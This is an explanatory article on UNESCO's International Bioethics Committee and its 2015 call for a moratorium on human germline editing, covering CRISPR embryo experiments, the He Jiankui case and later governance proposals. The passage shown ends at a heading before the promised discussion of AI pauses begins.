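# UNESCO's 2015 call for a moratorium on human germline editing, and its use in arguments for pausing AI

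## What was happening in gene editing in 2015, and who advises UNESCO on it?

The International Bioethics Committee (IBC) is a panel of independent experts that advises UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture. In October 2015, the *Report of the IBC on Updating Its Reflection on the Human Genome* called on the world's governments to agree on a moratorium on editing the human germline, the eggs, sperm and embryos through which parents pass DNA to their children. A new tool, CRISPR-Cas9, had put such editing within reach of an ordinary biology laboratory. Three years later, the Chinese researcher He Jiankui announced the birth of twins from embryos he had edited. The IBC's call has since come up in the debate over whether to pause the development of the most capable AI models.

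### Somatic editing, germline editing and embryos in a dish

A one-letter change in the gene HBB causes sickle-cell disease. The gene carries the instructions for part of haemoglobin, the protein that moves oxygen around the body. Someone who inherits the change from both parents makes red blood cells that stiffen, bend into a sickle shape and block small blood vessels.

Doctors can treat sickle-cell disease by collecting a patient's blood-forming stem cells, editing them in a laboratory and putting them back. This is called somatic editing. It changes DNA in body cells other than eggs, sperm or embryos, so the patient's children do not inherit the changes. In 2015 this was still a prospect for sickle-cell patients. By the end of 2023 British and American regulators had approved one such treatment, Casgevy, which switches the fetal form of haemoglobin back on rather than correcting the sickle-cell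 mutation. The IBC noted that several countries had accepted somatic gene therapy because its changes affect only the patient.

In germline editing, a clinician would correct the HBB gene in a fertilised egg. If all went well, every cell of the resulting child would carry the correction, including the child's eggs or sperm. Later generations could inherit the correction, along with any editing mistakes.

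Few families would need germline editing. When both parents are healthy carriers of a disease such as sickle-cell, on average one embryo in four has it, and a fertility clinic can test the embryos and transfer one of the others. Lanphier, Urnov and colleagues wrote in *Don't edit the human germ line* (2015) that testing was a much better option for parents who carry the same mutation. Editing would have a clear advantage only where both parents have sickle-cell disease, because all their embryos would have it too.

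Researchers can edit the HBB gene in a human embryo, let the embryo divide for a few days, read its DNA and discard it. Clinical use begins when somebody transfers an edited embryo to a womb to start a pregnancy. George Daley, a stem-cell biologist at Harvard Medical School, opposed any rush to the clinic but supported the laboratory work. He told Scientific American, in *Human Embryo Editing Sparks Epic Ethical Debate*, that researchers can answer some questions about early development only by studying human embryos. Much of the 2015 debate was about whether a halt should also cover laboratory research.

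### How CRISPR-Cas9 works, and how it goes wrong

CRISPR-Cas9 began as a bacterial defence against viruses. Cas9 is a protein that cuts both strands of DNA, and a short piece of RNA, called the guide, steers it to the right place. Up to 20 letters of the guide match the stretch of DNA that the researcher wants to cut, and Cas9 cuts where the guide pairs with that stretch, provided a particular three-letter tag sits beside it. The cell then repairs the break. Usually it rejoins the ends, losing or adding a few letters, which often disables the gene. Sometimes it copies a matching piece of DNA instead, so a researcher can introduce a new sequence by supplying a template that contains it. Correcting the sickle-cell mutation takes this second kind of repair. Researchers using CRISPR-Cas9 need only a new guide for each target, whereas with zinc-finger nucleases, an older tool, they had to engineer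 a new protein each time.

Two kinds of error matter for embryos, off-target edits and mosaicism. Off-target edits happen because Cas9 tolerates some mismatch between guide and DNA, up to five letters in human cancer cells, so it can also cut at places that merely resemble the target. Mosaicism happens when the embryo starts dividing before the editing has finished, which leaves its cells with different DNA. A child from a mosaic embryo might have corrected blood and uncorrected eggs, or the reverse, and a clinic that tests a few cells of the embryo learns little about the rest. Embryologists can't simply use more of the editing tool because, as Lanphier and colleagues pointed out, a higher dose makes both the correction and off-target cuts more likely.

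### The April 2015 experiment

These worries stopped being hypothetical on 18 April 2015, when the journal *Protein & Cell* published the first report of CRISPR-Cas9 editing in human embryos. *CRISPR/Cas9-mediated gene editing in human tripronuclear zygotes* (Liang, Xu and colleagues, 2015) described work by Junjiu Huang's team at Sun Yat-sen University in Guangzhou. The team used embryos from eggs fertilised by two sperm. Such embryos can grow for a few days in a dish but never develop normally in a womb, and fertility clinics discard them.

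The team targeted HBB, the sickle-cell gene, though they were interested in another inherited blood disease, β-thalassaemia. They supplied a template with six "silent" changes, which don't alter the protein, instead of one that would repair a mutation. The changes let them tell from an embryo's DNA whether it had copied the template.

| Stage | Embryos |
|---|---|
| Injected | 86 |
| Survived 48 hours | 71 |
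| Tested | 54 |
| Cut at HBB | 28 |
| Repaired from the team's template (the intended change) | 4 |
| Repaired from a neighbouring gene, HBD | 7 |

The first two numbers come from the news report that Scientific American reprinted as *Chinese Scientists Genetically Modify Human Embryos*. Liang and colleagues reported the other counts and put survival at about 80%.

Four of the 54 tested embryos carried the intended change, and the edited embryos were mosaic. The seven in the last row are in some ways more worrying, because Cas9 cut their DNA in the right place and they still ended up with the wrong sequence. HBD is so similar to HBB that these embryos used it as the repair template and copied in four unintended DNA letters.

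The team also found off-target edits in the embryos. They had first tested their guide in a standard line of cultured human cells and checked the seven sites where it was most likely to cut by mistake. They found no stray cuts, and 14 of the 29 DNA copies they sequenced matched the template. In embryos, the same guide cut at two of those seven sites, and when the team sequenced the protein-coding DNA of six embryos, they found two more stray cuts, both inside genes. They had learned rather little about embryos from the good results in the cell line. Liang and colleagues also thought they had undercounted the stray cuts, since protein-coding DNA is only a small part of the genome. They concluded that testing embryos before transfer could not predict the outcome, because of the mosaicism.

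Huang told Scientific American that for normal embryos "you need to be close to 100%", and that this was why the team had stopped. Critics said that the team's embryos, which had an extra set of chromosomes, might be more error-prone than normal ones. Huang granted that nobody could know, since nobody had reported editing normal embryos. George Church, a Harvard geneticist, told Scientific American that the team had not used the latest methods, which could have avoided or reduced many of the problems. Both objections seem fair, but they bear on how quickly the technique might improve, and neither supports starting a pregnancy with the technique as it stood in April 2015.

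### The scientists' own calls for restraint

The paper surprised few people in the field. Rumours of such experiments had been going round since the start of the year, and two groups of scientists had published warnings in March.

Edward Lanphier and colleagues went first, in *Nature*, and asked for more. They proposed a voluntary moratorium in which scientists would agree not to modify the DNA of human reproductive cells at all, even in research. After the Guangzhou paper, Lanphier told Scientific American that "we need to pause this research". He and his co-authors feared unpredictable effects on later generations and a slide towards enhancement, meaning edits with no medical purpose. All five worked in somatic editing, and they openly said they feared that a public outcry over embryos could hold back their own field. Lanphier was president of Sangamo BioSciences, which was running trials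 of edited immune cells against HIV. Their commercial interest helps explain why they wanted to stop research as well as clinical use, though it doesn't make their argument wrong.

A week later, in *Science*, Baltimore, Berg and colleagues (2015), in *A Prudent Path Forward*, drew it somewhere else. Most of the 18 authors had met in Napa, California, that January. They included Jennifer Doudna, one of the developers of CRISPR-Cas9, and the Napa group included veterans of the 1970s debates over recombinant DNA, when biologists had paused some of their own gene-splicing experiments. They asked for steps to "strongly discourage" any clinical use, even in countries whose laws might allow it, while scientists and governments discussed the implications. They did not use the word moratorium. And they wanted more laboratory research, in human as well as animal systems, on the ground that nobody could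 decide about clinical use without knowing how well the tool worked. (This group had business interests too. Doudna and Church had co-founded Editas Medicine, a company developing genome-editing treatments.)

*Moral reasons to edit the human genome* describes positions that other bodies took that year. The International Society for Stem Cell Research called for a moratorium on clinical use but supported laboratory research. The US National Institutes of Health refused to fund any editing of embryos, which kept federal money out of the work but did not make it illegal.

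The disagreement is over whether embryo research can go ahead without leading to clinical use. Lanphier thought it could not, because after each paper another laboratory would try to improve on the result, and he told Scientific American that the Guangzhou results supplied the data his group had pointed to. But his group could cite those error rates only because somebody had run the experiment, which is more or less the *Science* group's point. The philosophers Gyngell, Douglas and Savulescu, in *Germ-line editing*, called the reasoning for a research moratorium "seriously flawed", since in vitro fertilisation also had unpredictable effects on future generations when doctors introduced it. That is a good reply to the argument from unpredictability, but a much less effective one to the worry about a backlash, which is a guess about public reaction.

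None of these people could compel anyone, and the law was patchy. Lanphier and colleagues counted about 40 countries that discouraged or banned germline modification. In western Europe, 15 of 22 countries prohibited it. Many other countries had no explicit legislation. Scientific American reported that editing embryos in a laboratory was legal in China and in many US states.

### Who speaks for UNESCO

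UNESCO's highest body is its General Conference, the assembly of all its member states, which adopts its declarations, recommendations and treaties. The IBC ranks far below it. In an evaluation of its own bioethics programme, UNESCO (2017) described the committee as 36 independent experts appointed by the Director-General. No two may come from the same country, and they serve in a personal capacity, not as representatives of their governments.

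Governments have a separate, similarly named body, the Intergovernmental Bioethics Committee (IGBC). The General Conference elects its 36 member states for four-year terms, and the committee examines the experts' advice at least once every two years. The IGBC discussed a draft of the 2015 report that July and sent comments, but the experts adopted the final text. According to the UK National Commission for UNESCO, in *Rules of Procedure of the International Bioethics Committee*, the IBC adopts its advice by consensus and submits it to the Director-General, who passes it to the member states, the Executive Board and the General Conference.

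No step on that route obliges a state to act. Lawyers use the term "soft law" for declarations, recommendations and guidelines that states may endorse but no court enforces. An IBC report is weaker still until states take it up, because no government has voted for it. "UNESCO's call for a moratorium" therefore loosely describes a call by UNESCO's advisers. Those advisers also had little staff support. UNESCO counted six headquarters staff in its bioethics and science-ethics section in June 2017, and found that the IBC's reports had reached few readers beyond specialists.

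### The 1997 texts, and what "moratorium" means

The committee had a firmer basis in UNESCO's *Universal Declaration on the Human Genome and Human Rights*, which the General Conference adopted unanimously on 11 November 1997. In Article 1 the member states declared that the genome underlies the unity of the human family and that "in a symbolic sense, it is the heritage of humanity". The word "symbolic" matters because nobody was claiming common ownership of anyone's DNA. But if the genome is a shared inheritance, even symbolically, a change passed down the generations is no longer a private matter between a couple and their doctor.

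In Article 11 of the Declaration, the states ruled out reproductive cloning, the making of a child as a genetic copy of another person, as contrary to human dignity. They did not prohibit germline editing. They mentioned germline interventions only in Article 24, as an example of practices that "could be" contrary to dignity, and gave the IBC the job of advising on such practices. The committee's 2015 report was in that sense a response to a request made 18 years earlier. The Declaration is soft law, and UNESCO refers to a "moral commitment" in its introduction to the text.

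The other text is a treaty, the Convention on Human Rights and Biomedicine, which was opened for signature in Oviedo, Spain, in April 1997 by the Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation separate from the European Union. Article 13 of this Oviedo Convention allows interventions to modify the human genome only for preventive, diagnostic or therapeutic purposes, and only if they do not aim to change the genome of any descendants. It therefore permits somatic treatment of sickle-cell disease but prohibits correcting the same gene in an embryo for transfer to a womb, however good the medical reason. The Convention binds only the states that have ratified it. In 2015 the United Kingdom and Germany had not signed it, and China and the United States were not parties to it either.

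Article 13 is a ban. It has no built-in end, and the parties would have to amend the treaty to lift it. A moratorium is a temporary halt that ends on a set date or when stated conditions are met. If it depends on conditions, somebody has to judge when they are met. In 2015 the IBC asked states for a binding international ban on reproductive cloning and, in a neighbouring item of the same list, called for a moratorium on germline engineering. The moratorium was to last at least until there was adequate proof that the procedures were safe and worked as treatments.

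## What did the committee ask for, and on what grounds?

The International Bioethics Committee's request for a moratorium is one line in a list of demands on governments, in a 30-page report that is mostly about other subjects. The report covers consumer genetic tests, personalised medicine, biobanks and prenatal blood tests before gene editing, which shares a chapter with cloning, eggs and sperm grown from other cells, and mitochondrial transfer. Mitochondrial transfer uses a donor's egg to give a couple's embryo healthy mitochondria, the parts of a cell that produce energy and have a little DNA of their own.

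The committee started work before anyone had reported using CRISPR-Cas9 on a human embryo. A small working group wrote a concept note in 2014, and the experts discussed it that September in Paris, in a joint session with the governments' committee, the IGBC. Gènéthique, in *21ème Session du Comité international de bioéthique de l’UNESCO à Paris*, listed four topics for the update. Germline editing was not among them, so it seems to have been added late. A larger group later wrote the draft that went to the IGBC in July 2015, and the experts adopted a revised text at their 22nd session that October. The science in the report is thin. The committee gave the Guangzhou experiment two sentences, and the nine entries in the report's bibliography are all declarations, treaties, guidelines or ethics reviews.

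Governments did influence the text. Langlois (2017), in *The global governance of human cloning*, compared the June draft with the final version. The draft proposed a new global forum of scientists and bioethicists, under the United Nations, to study what the new techniques might lead to. The IGBC called the recommendations "pertinent and timely" but stressed that UNESCO was the right place to discuss a ban on cloning. The committee dropped the forum from the final version and pointed instead to the UN's existing agencies and UNESCO's own "pivotal role". Langlois suspects that the IGBC did not want to give up its role to another body.

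### Two wordings, and a ban next door

The committee made its request twice, and the two versions differ. The table sets them beside its request on reproductive cloning.

| | Germline editing (executive summary) | Germline editing (paragraph 118) | Reproductive cloning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request | A moratorium | A moratorium | A legally binding international ban |
| Reason | Safety and efficacy not "adequately proven as treatments" | Concerns about safety and about ethical implications | No medical or ethical argument in its favour |
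| End | Not before that proof exists | None given | None intended |

Strictly speaking, the two versions on germline editing are compatible. The committee wrote "at least as long as" in the summary, so ethical concerns could extend the moratorium even after the technique was proven safe. But a minister who read only the summary would reasonably conclude that the moratorium was about safety and would end once the technique worked.

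The summary's condition for germline editing, that procedures be "adequately proven" as treatments, appears to come from paragraph 118. There the committee was quoting the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, a British advisory body, on mitochondrial transfer, and added that even scientists had not agreed on what would count as "acceptably safe and effective". The summary did not specify who would decide what counted as adequate proof.

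The committee wanted a permanent ban on cloning because it saw no case for the practice. But it thought gene therapy might be "a watershed in the history of medicine", which is a good reason not to ban it permanently.

UNESCO also had a long, discouraging history with attempts to ban cloning. As Langlois recounts, France and Germany asked the UN General Assembly for a treaty against reproductive cloning in 2001. Almost nobody in the debates that followed supported reproductive cloning, but some states feared that banning it alone would imply approval of cloning embryos for research, while others wanted to keep that research legal. After four years the General Assembly settled for an ambiguous, non-binding declaration, with 84 states in favour, 34 against and 37 abstaining. An IBC working group recommended a convention in 2008, withdrew the idea in 2009 and revived it in 2010, and the committee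 dropped the matter in 2011.

### Safety, and descendants who cannot consent

In paragraph 105 the International Bioethics Committee began with a rule that holds for any drug, that doctors must not use it on people unless it is safe. It then gave reasons for particular care with embryos. The person who bears the risk has not agreed to it and may pass the changes on to children who haven't agreed either. And scientists know little about how genes interact, so by removing one harmful predisposition they may create another risk just as serious. (Elsewhere the committee mentioned sickle-cell disease and malaria as a case where a variant that matters for one disease lowers the risk of another.)

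This is a convincing argument for waiting in 2015, given the Guangzhou results. The part about consent is harder to assess, because nobody consents to being conceived or to the genes they get. If lack of consent were decisive, it would rule out ordinary reproduction too.

v. Hammerstein, Eggel and Biller-Andorno (2019), in *Is selecting better than modifying?*, took up this problem by comparing germline editing with embryo testing, which many countries already allow. They drew on the philosopher Derek Parfit's "non-identity problem": a decision that determines who will exist cannot harm the person who results, since that person would otherwise not have existed. Suppose the parents will transfer an embryo only if it has been through editing. Then the child's alternative was never to be born, and on Parfit's reasoning the editing did the child no harm. But suppose the parents would have transferred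 the embryo anyway. Then the same child would have been born unedited, and a botched edit does harm that child. So consent adds little as a separate objection. What it does is raise the standard of proof, since the patient can't weigh the risk.

The committee's standard, proof that germline editing works as a treatment, may be impossible to meet under a moratorium, a difficulty the committee did not discuss. Such proof normally comes from treating people. Experiments on animals and on embryos in a dish can show whether an edit lands in the right place, but researchers can learn its lifelong effects only by following children born with the edit, and eventually their children. If the moratorium lasts until there is proof but forbids the trials needed to get it, someone will at some point have to decide that laboratory evidence is enough.

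### Dignity and the heritage of humanity

Paragraph 107 rests on the 1997 Declaration, in which UNESCO's member states called the genome the symbolic heritage of humanity. The committee compared the genome with UNESCO's world heritage sites, which have outstanding value and which each generation should protect and hand on. It reasoned that if the genome underlies the unity and equal dignity of all people, doctors should intervene in it only to prevent, diagnose or treat disease, and never in a way that changes descendants. Otherwise, it argued, equal dignity would be at risk and eugenics, the attempt to breed better people, would return disguised as a wish for a better life.

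It isn't clear that the committee endorsed all of this. It introduced the central claim with the words "the argument is made that" and cited the Oviedo Convention's prohibition in support.

The committee asked for a moratorium on human germline editing, citing both safety and human dignity. Coghlan, in *Heritable human genome editing*, calls these two sorts of reason "pragmatic" and "principled", and notes that pragmatic reasons justify a temporary moratorium while principled ones point to a permanent prohibition. If a clinic could correct the sickle-cell mutation in every embryo, with no stray cuts and no mosaicism, the safety objection would lapse, but the dignity objection would remain because the child's descendants would still carry the correction. If the committee fully accepted the dignity argument in paragraph 107, it should therefore have asked for a ban.

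Bioethicists have criticized the principled reasons on several grounds. v. Hammerstein and colleagues point out that there is no single human genome to preserve. An average person's DNA differs from the reference sequence at 4.1 to 5 million places, and the mix changes with every generation. This weakens the comparison with heritage sites, since a curator can try to keep a cathedral as it is. Replacing a disease-causing variant with the ordinary version of the same gene adds nothing new to the gene pool. It only makes the disease-causing variant a little rarer, as embryo testing also does. *Germline Genetic Modification and Identity* (2017) questions whether the Council of Europe's older idea of a right to inherit an unaltered genome could or should include a right to inherit disease.

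In paragraph 105, the committee also worries about people being "designed on demand" by somebody else. This resembles an argument by the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who held that people can see themselves as free and equal partly because nobody chose their genes. Critics reply that this exaggerates what genes do and neglects upbringing. *Rereading Habermas in Times of CRISPR-cas* (2022) answers that the criticism depends on one particular, "instrumentalist" reading of Habermas. The criticism is awkward for the committee, which itself warned in paragraph 25 against overestimating the influence of genes. v. Hammerstein and colleagues add that parents who edit an embryo for the child's health are not treating the child merely as a means.

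Coghlan reports two replies from defenders of the prohibition. The legal scholar Britta van Beers accuses the critics of impoverishing human rights by leaving out their collective side. Coghlan finds this unpersuasive because the idea that human rights protect the species was new in the two 1997 texts. Roberto Andorno, another defender, accepts that human rights protect only people who exist, and appeals instead to the dignity of humankind as a whole. Coghlan thinks this concedes too much, because the prohibitions are in human-rights texts.

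Coghlan's own reconstruction is more promising. People across the world agree that everyone has human rights simply by being human, but they disagree about why, and the agreement is recent and fragile. Editing that produced markedly different kinds of people might break it. On this view, a prohibition works like the clauses in human-rights treaties that stop anyone from using their rights to destroy the rights of others. Coghlan adds that a permanent, absolute ban would need much more argument, including an explanation of why embryo testing and mitochondrial transfer don't pose the same threat. The argument is a serious one against creating markedly different kinds of people, but it has much less force against giving a child the version of the HBB gene that most people already have.

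### Enhancement, and clinics abroad

In paragraph 111 the committee distinguished enhancement from the "barbarous projects" of eliminating people whom others judged imperfect. It objected that enhancement would weaken the idea that equality means respecting people whatever their endowments. People who could not afford enhancement, or did not want it, might face new discrimination. The committee concluded that medical reasons should set the limit.

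The worry about enhancement would count just as much against somatic enhancement, and it does not apply to a couple who both have sickle-cell disease and want a child without it. It also requires a workable line between medical and non-medical uses. Alison Hall of the PHG Foundation, a British health-policy organisation, called that line "often somewhat arbitrary" in a review that UK Human Rights Blog's *The Human Genome and Human Rights recommendations* summarised. Even so, the worry persuaded some of the committee's critics, including v. Hammerstein and colleagues, who reject the argument from dignity. They still want reproductive use on hold until countries have thorough laws against non-medical enhancement, however good the safety data are before then.

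In paragraph 112 the committee said that research and the market for its results are global. Patients already travel abroad for fertility treatment and surrogacy, so "what becomes legal in one single country becomes allowed". The committee concluded that states should accept a shared responsibility and avoid a race to be first.

The quoted claim is too strong if taken literally, because a national ban keeps a procedure out of local clinics and many patients can't afford to go abroad. But the first birth from an edited embryo requires only one permissive country, and some countries might have allowed it. Technology Networks' *UNESCO Calls for Ban on “Editing” of Human DNA* cited a 2014 Hokkaido University study of 39 countries. Twenty-nine had a ban on germline editing, though four of those bans were guidelines without legal force, and the other ten countries had ambiguous rules.

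The committee's argument in paragraph 112 supports a common rule but leaves open what that rule should be. A worldwide standard that allowed editing for sickle-cell disease would address medical tourism as effectively as a moratorium. The argument also implies that a moratorium only among willing states would do little. To address the race, the committee suggested withholding public money from "spectacular" work without a sound medical reason, and in some cases prohibiting it. Withholding public money would not stop privately funded researchers.

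### Who would decide

The International Bioethics Committee sketched a way of deciding. States would give up the option of acting alone on heritable changes, though they could still adopt stricter rules at home (paragraph 116). Researchers around the world would assess safety (paragraph 110). The United Nations, through its agencies, would make the "fundamental normative decisions" under the precautionary principle, by which uncertainty about a serious harm counts as a reason to hold back (paragraph 117). The committee took the principle to mean that scientists must largely agree a technique is safe before anyone gives it "any further consideration". The ethical decision would therefore come after the one on safety, which fits the "at least" in the summary.

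The recommendation lacks most of what an actual moratorium would need. The committee set no date for an end or a review. It named no body that could declare the condition met, and its phrase "the United Nations, through its several agencies" could mean UNESCO, the World Health Organization or the General Assembly. It proposed no monitoring of laboratories or clinics and no penalty for a state or scientist who went ahead. Elsewhere in the report the committee was more specific, asking for an international registry of DNA variants and for binding law on cloning.

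The committee also never said whether the moratorium covered research. Its phrase "genome engineering of the human germline" describes what the Guangzhou team did in a dish. The words "as treatments" and the repeated concern about future generations suggest that the committee had clinical use in mind, but in paragraph 113 it asked researchers to prefer methods that avoid destroying embryos, and noted that its readers would never agree on an embryo's moral status. A government could therefore cite the report to justify either stopping laboratory work or funding it. Lanphier's group and the *Science* article had both made their positions on research clear six months earlier.

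Peter Mills of the Nuffield Council argues in *A genome editing month* (2019) that a halt just before clinical use comes too late, because by then people are asking how to proceed ethically rather than whether to proceed. An effective moratorium would probably have to extend to research, though scientists could still study basic questions such as how embryos repair their DNA. Mills sees a deeper problem in that no institution above the level of states has the authority to maintain a moratorium. He calls the committee's request "a cry into the wilderness" and the first explicit call for a moratorium. It was not the first unless he means calls from international bodies, because Lanphier and colleagues had asked for one in March 2015.

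Hall called the recommendations "unashamedly aspirational" and "symbolic". The example UK Human Rights Blog gives is a plan for an international registry of biobanks, for which the committee had offered no practical steps. The blog also dismisses international consensus on gene editing as unachievable, given China's progress. Hall's criticism seems too harsh when applied to the moratorium. Harmonising the world's biobanks would take years, whereas a moratorium on clinical use mainly means that states don't allow something most of the countries in the Hokkaido study had already banned. "Symbolic" is a fairer criticism of the lack of machinery for carrying out the recommendations. Hall also thought that more scientific expertise would have produced sounder recommendations, and the bibliography tends to support her.

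### What readers heard, and what states adopted

UNESCO publicised the report on Monday 5 October 2015, and some coverage called the proposed moratorium a ban. The Peninsula's *UNESCO experts call for ban on genetic 'editing'* (2015) had "ban" in its headline and "halt" in its first sentence. Technology Networks also put "ban" in its headline and attributed it to UNESCO, but its article correctly reported that independent experts had proposed a moratorium. The press office may be partly to blame, because Gènéthique's *How can the human genome heritage of humanity be protected* quotes the press release as explaining the moratorium as "a temporary ban".

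The committee wanted a broad discussion but did not make public debate a condition for lifting the moratorium, although UN News' *UN panel warns against 'designer babies' and eugenics* described a moratorium "pending wider public debate". Members serve in a personal capacity, whatever other posts they hold, so NDTV's statement that the panel included "government ministers" might wrongly suggest that governments had backed the call.

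UN News, Technology Networks and NDTV all reported the call for a temporary halt but left out the condition about proven safety and efficacy. They also quoted the sentence from paragraph 107 about never changing descendants, which is a reason for a permanent halt, but dropped the words "the argument is made that".

There is no sign that UNESCO's member states ever adopted the request. The closest they came was in July 2015, when the IGBC, a committee of 36 states, approved a draft. According to Langlois, the United States was no longer on the committee. For comparison, the experts and the IGBC did finally agree on a cloning ban, but by March 2017 UNESCO had still not begun to draft a treaty, and the experts' work programme for 2016 and 2017 did not mention cloning.

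## Did the call have any effect? From He Jiankui to 2026

UNESCO's member states did not act on the committee's request, but scientists soon set their own conditions for germline editing, which had more influence. In December 2015 the US National Academies, Britain's Royal Society and the Chinese Academy of Sciences held a three-day summit in Washington. Its organisers concluded, in the National Academies' *On Human Gene Editing* (2015), that any clinical use of germline editing would be "irresponsible" until researchers had resolved the safety and efficacy issues, weighing risks and benefits against the alternatives, and until there was "broad societal consensus" that the proposed use was appropriate.

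The first condition is close to the IBC's demand for proof, but it is harder to meet because it mentions alternatives such as embryo testing. The IBC had also cited ethical concerns without saying what would settle them. In the second condition, the organisers answered that public agreement would, but they gave no way of measuring it. They left the decision to each nation, whereas the IBC had wanted the United Nations to make it. They did not use the word moratorium, and they said laboratory research should proceed as long as nobody used the edited cells to start a pregnancy.

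In 2017 the US academies went further, accepting in a new report that clinical trials might one day go ahead if there were compelling medical reasons, no reasonable alternative and strict oversight.

### He Jiankui's experiment

He Jiankui was an associate professor at the Southern University of Science and Technology in Shenzhen. He wanted to disable CCR5, the gene for a protein that HIV uses to enter cells. A few people are born with a variant of the gene that lacks 32 DNA letters, and it seems to protect them against most strains of the virus.

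According to Xinhua's *Three jailed in China's "gene-edited babies" trial* (2019), He Jiankui's team recruited eight couples in which the man had HIV and the woman did not. The offer included fertility treatment, which Chinese rules generally denied to men with HIV, so the couples had a reason to accept that had little to do with editing. The consent forms were incomplete, and in *Legal reflections on the case of genome-edited babies*, Liu (2020) considered it unknown whether the team had obtained real informed consent. The team also forged an ethics certificate. The court found that the doctors who transferred the embryos did not know about the editing, according to the South China Morning Post's *China’s gene-editing ‘Frankenstein’ jailed for three years in modified baby case*.

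Two women became pregnant, and twin girls were born in October 2018 and a third child in 2019. The edits changed CCR5 in ways that differ from the natural variant, and by He Jiankui's account the twins were mosaic, with both working and disabled copies of the gene. Some strains of HIV use a different protein to enter cells, and people without working CCR5 may be more vulnerable to influenza and West Nile virus. The children were therefore exposed to an unknown risk for a benefit that nobody has shown they received. He Jiankui said in January 2026 that all three were healthy, but no independent body has assessed them, according to a Chinese article on embryo editing, *这项研究刚挂出预印本，科学界就吵了起来* (莫, 2026).

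He Jiankui had planned to announce the births at a second international summit, in Hong Kong. On 25 November 2018, just before it opened, MIT Technology Review found his entry in the Chinese trials registry and published the story, and he responded with YouTube videos the same day. The authorities suspended his research that week. On 30 December 2019 a Shenzhen court convicted him and two colleagues of illegal medical practice, after all three pleaded guilty. It sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan, about $430,000.

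Chinese rules already prohibited what He Jiankui did. Liu cites the guideline on assisted reproduction, which barred manipulating the genomes of embryos for reproduction. Zou, Li and Tao (2025), in *Regulatory framework of human germline and heritable genome editing in China*, cite a 2003 guideline on stem-cell research and note that breaching it carried no specific charge or sentence. Prosecutors therefore used Article 336 of the Criminal Law, on practising medicine without a licence. A licensed fertility doctor who did the same might have been much harder to convict. In 2020, China made the transfer of edited embryos a specific crime, with up to seven years in prison in serious cases.

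Neither Xinhua's report of the trial nor Liu's commentary mentions the International Bioethics Committee. He Jiankui himself maintained that he had followed the US academies' 2017 recommendations, according to Scientific American's *CRISPR-Edited Babies Arrived, and Regulators Are Still Racing to Catch Up*.

### A failed call, or a norm at work?

The declarations of 2015 did not stop He Jiankui, a researcher in China, from starting two pregnancies with edited embryos, even though China's academy had co-hosted the Washington summit. Cohen (2019), in *New call to ban gene-edited babies divides biologists*, counted at least half a dozen scientists who knew of his plans or of what he had done and kept quiet at his request. Greely (2019), in *How Should Science Respond to CRISPR'd Babies?*, adds that those named said they had tried to talk him out of it. One of them, Matthew Porteus of Stanford,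 had thought about telling someone but did not know where to go, and neither the IBC nor the summit's organisers had set up a way to report such work.

There is also evidence for the opposite conclusion. Within a day or so, 122 Chinese scientists had signed a statement against the experiment, and the Hong Kong summit's organisers judged that it failed to conform with international norms (National Academies, *Statement by the Organizing Committee of the Second International Summit*, 2018). They could make that judgment only if such norms already existed. In June 2019 the Russian biologist Denis Rebrikov announced that he wanted to create more edited babies, but by October he had said he would wait for his health ministry's approval. No further births seem to have been announced since.

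On balance the norm did little to prevent the experiment, though it helped a good deal in punishing it. He Jiankui always meant to go public, and Greely thinks he expected a hero's welcome, so his secrecy and forgery may not show that he knew he was breaking a rule. If Greely is right, he believed that success would excuse him, and his prison sentence showed everyone else that it would not. Greely wanted scientists to strengthen the deterrent by shunning him, with journals refusing his papers and funders refusing his applications. *Addressing Conflicts of Interest and Conflicts of Commitment in Public Advocacy* names the scandal as a major cause of the hesitancy that followed. The case itself may have deterred scientists more than anything written in 2015.

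### The 2019 proposal

The Hong Kong organisers condemned the experiment but added that it was time to define a "responsible translational pathway" towards clinical trials. They did not repeat the condition about societal consensus. Greely called this a self-inflicted wound, because the public could take it to mean that scientists would decide alone.

In March 2019, 18 scientists and ethicists from seven countries replied in *Nature* with the most detailed plan so far. They included Emmanuelle Charpentier and Feng Zhang, two pioneers of CRISPR editing.

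| | IBC, October 2015 | Washington summit, December 2015 | *Nature* proposal, March 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form | Moratorium agreed by states | Clinical use "irresponsible" | Voluntary national pledges |
| Earliest end | Proof of safety and efficacy | Safety resolved and broad societal consensus | After a fixed period, perhaps five years |
| Laboratory research | Unclear | Should proceed | Exempt |
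| Who decides | The United Nations | Each nation | Each nation, after international consultation |

After the fixed period, a country could keep its halt or allow one specific use. To allow it, the country would have to give public notice, consult other nations for perhaps two years, evaluate the case openly and establish that its society broadly agreed. No court would enforce these steps, but Eric Lander, one of the 18, told Cohen that "you can enforce by international opprobrium".

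Francis Collins, the director of the US National Institutes of Health, wanted a moratorium "put into effect immediately", according to Axios' *NIH and experts call for global moratorium on editing human embryos* (2019). Paul Berg signed the new proposal, but David Baltimore, who had written the 2015 *Science* article with him, called such a ban "draconian". Jennifer Doudna turned down an invitation from Zhang to join, according to the Los Angeles Times (2019), and told Scientific American that "moratorium" implied an end to discussion. Helen O'Neill, a geneticist at University College London, saw no need for a moratorium because so many countries already forbade the practice, and feared that researchers would lose their funding. The US academies and the Royal Society neither endorsed nor rejected a moratorium. They said they shared the proposal's concerns and offered a commission to define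 criteria for clinical trials, according to the National Academies' *Statement on Call for Moratorium on and International Governance Framework* (2019).

Baltimore and Lander agreed that nobody should edit an embryo for a pregnancy yet. Greely called the quarrel "in part political theater" because the earlier statements already amounted to a moratorium with conditions. That seems right about 2019, but the two camps disagreed about what should happen later. With criteria from the academies' commission, a scientist would know what evidence to bring to a regulator, whereas under the *Nature* plan, a government would first have to defend its decision in public, at home and abroad.

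Some of the resistance to the word "moratorium" seems to come from a fear that a temporary halt will become a ban. The history is mixed. The Reagan administration froze federal funding for fetal cell transplants in 1988, and the Clinton administration lifted the freeze in 1993. Influenza researchers who paused work on the H5N1 virus in 2012 expected to stop for 60 days and stopped for about a year. The first halt depended on an election to end and the second overran, but both ended, and somebody clearly had the power to end them. However, for three decades Congress has used a clause in its spending bills to bar federal money for most research that creates or destroys human embryos. Politicians can renew that halt without making a new case for it, so it may last indefinitely.

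The World Health Organization also avoided the word "moratorium". Margaret Hamburg, who co-chaired its 18-member expert committee, told Scientific American that this was because nobody could say who had the authority to impose one, how to enforce it or how to decide when it was over. The IBC had left the same questions open. In July 2019 the WHO's director-general nevertheless asked regulators in all countries not to allow further work until they had properly considered its implications, which amounted to a moratorium. The committee recommended a registry of clinical studies. Its final framework, published in 2021, set out ethical principles and proposals for international governance, and left each country to decide what to adopt.

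### What held people back

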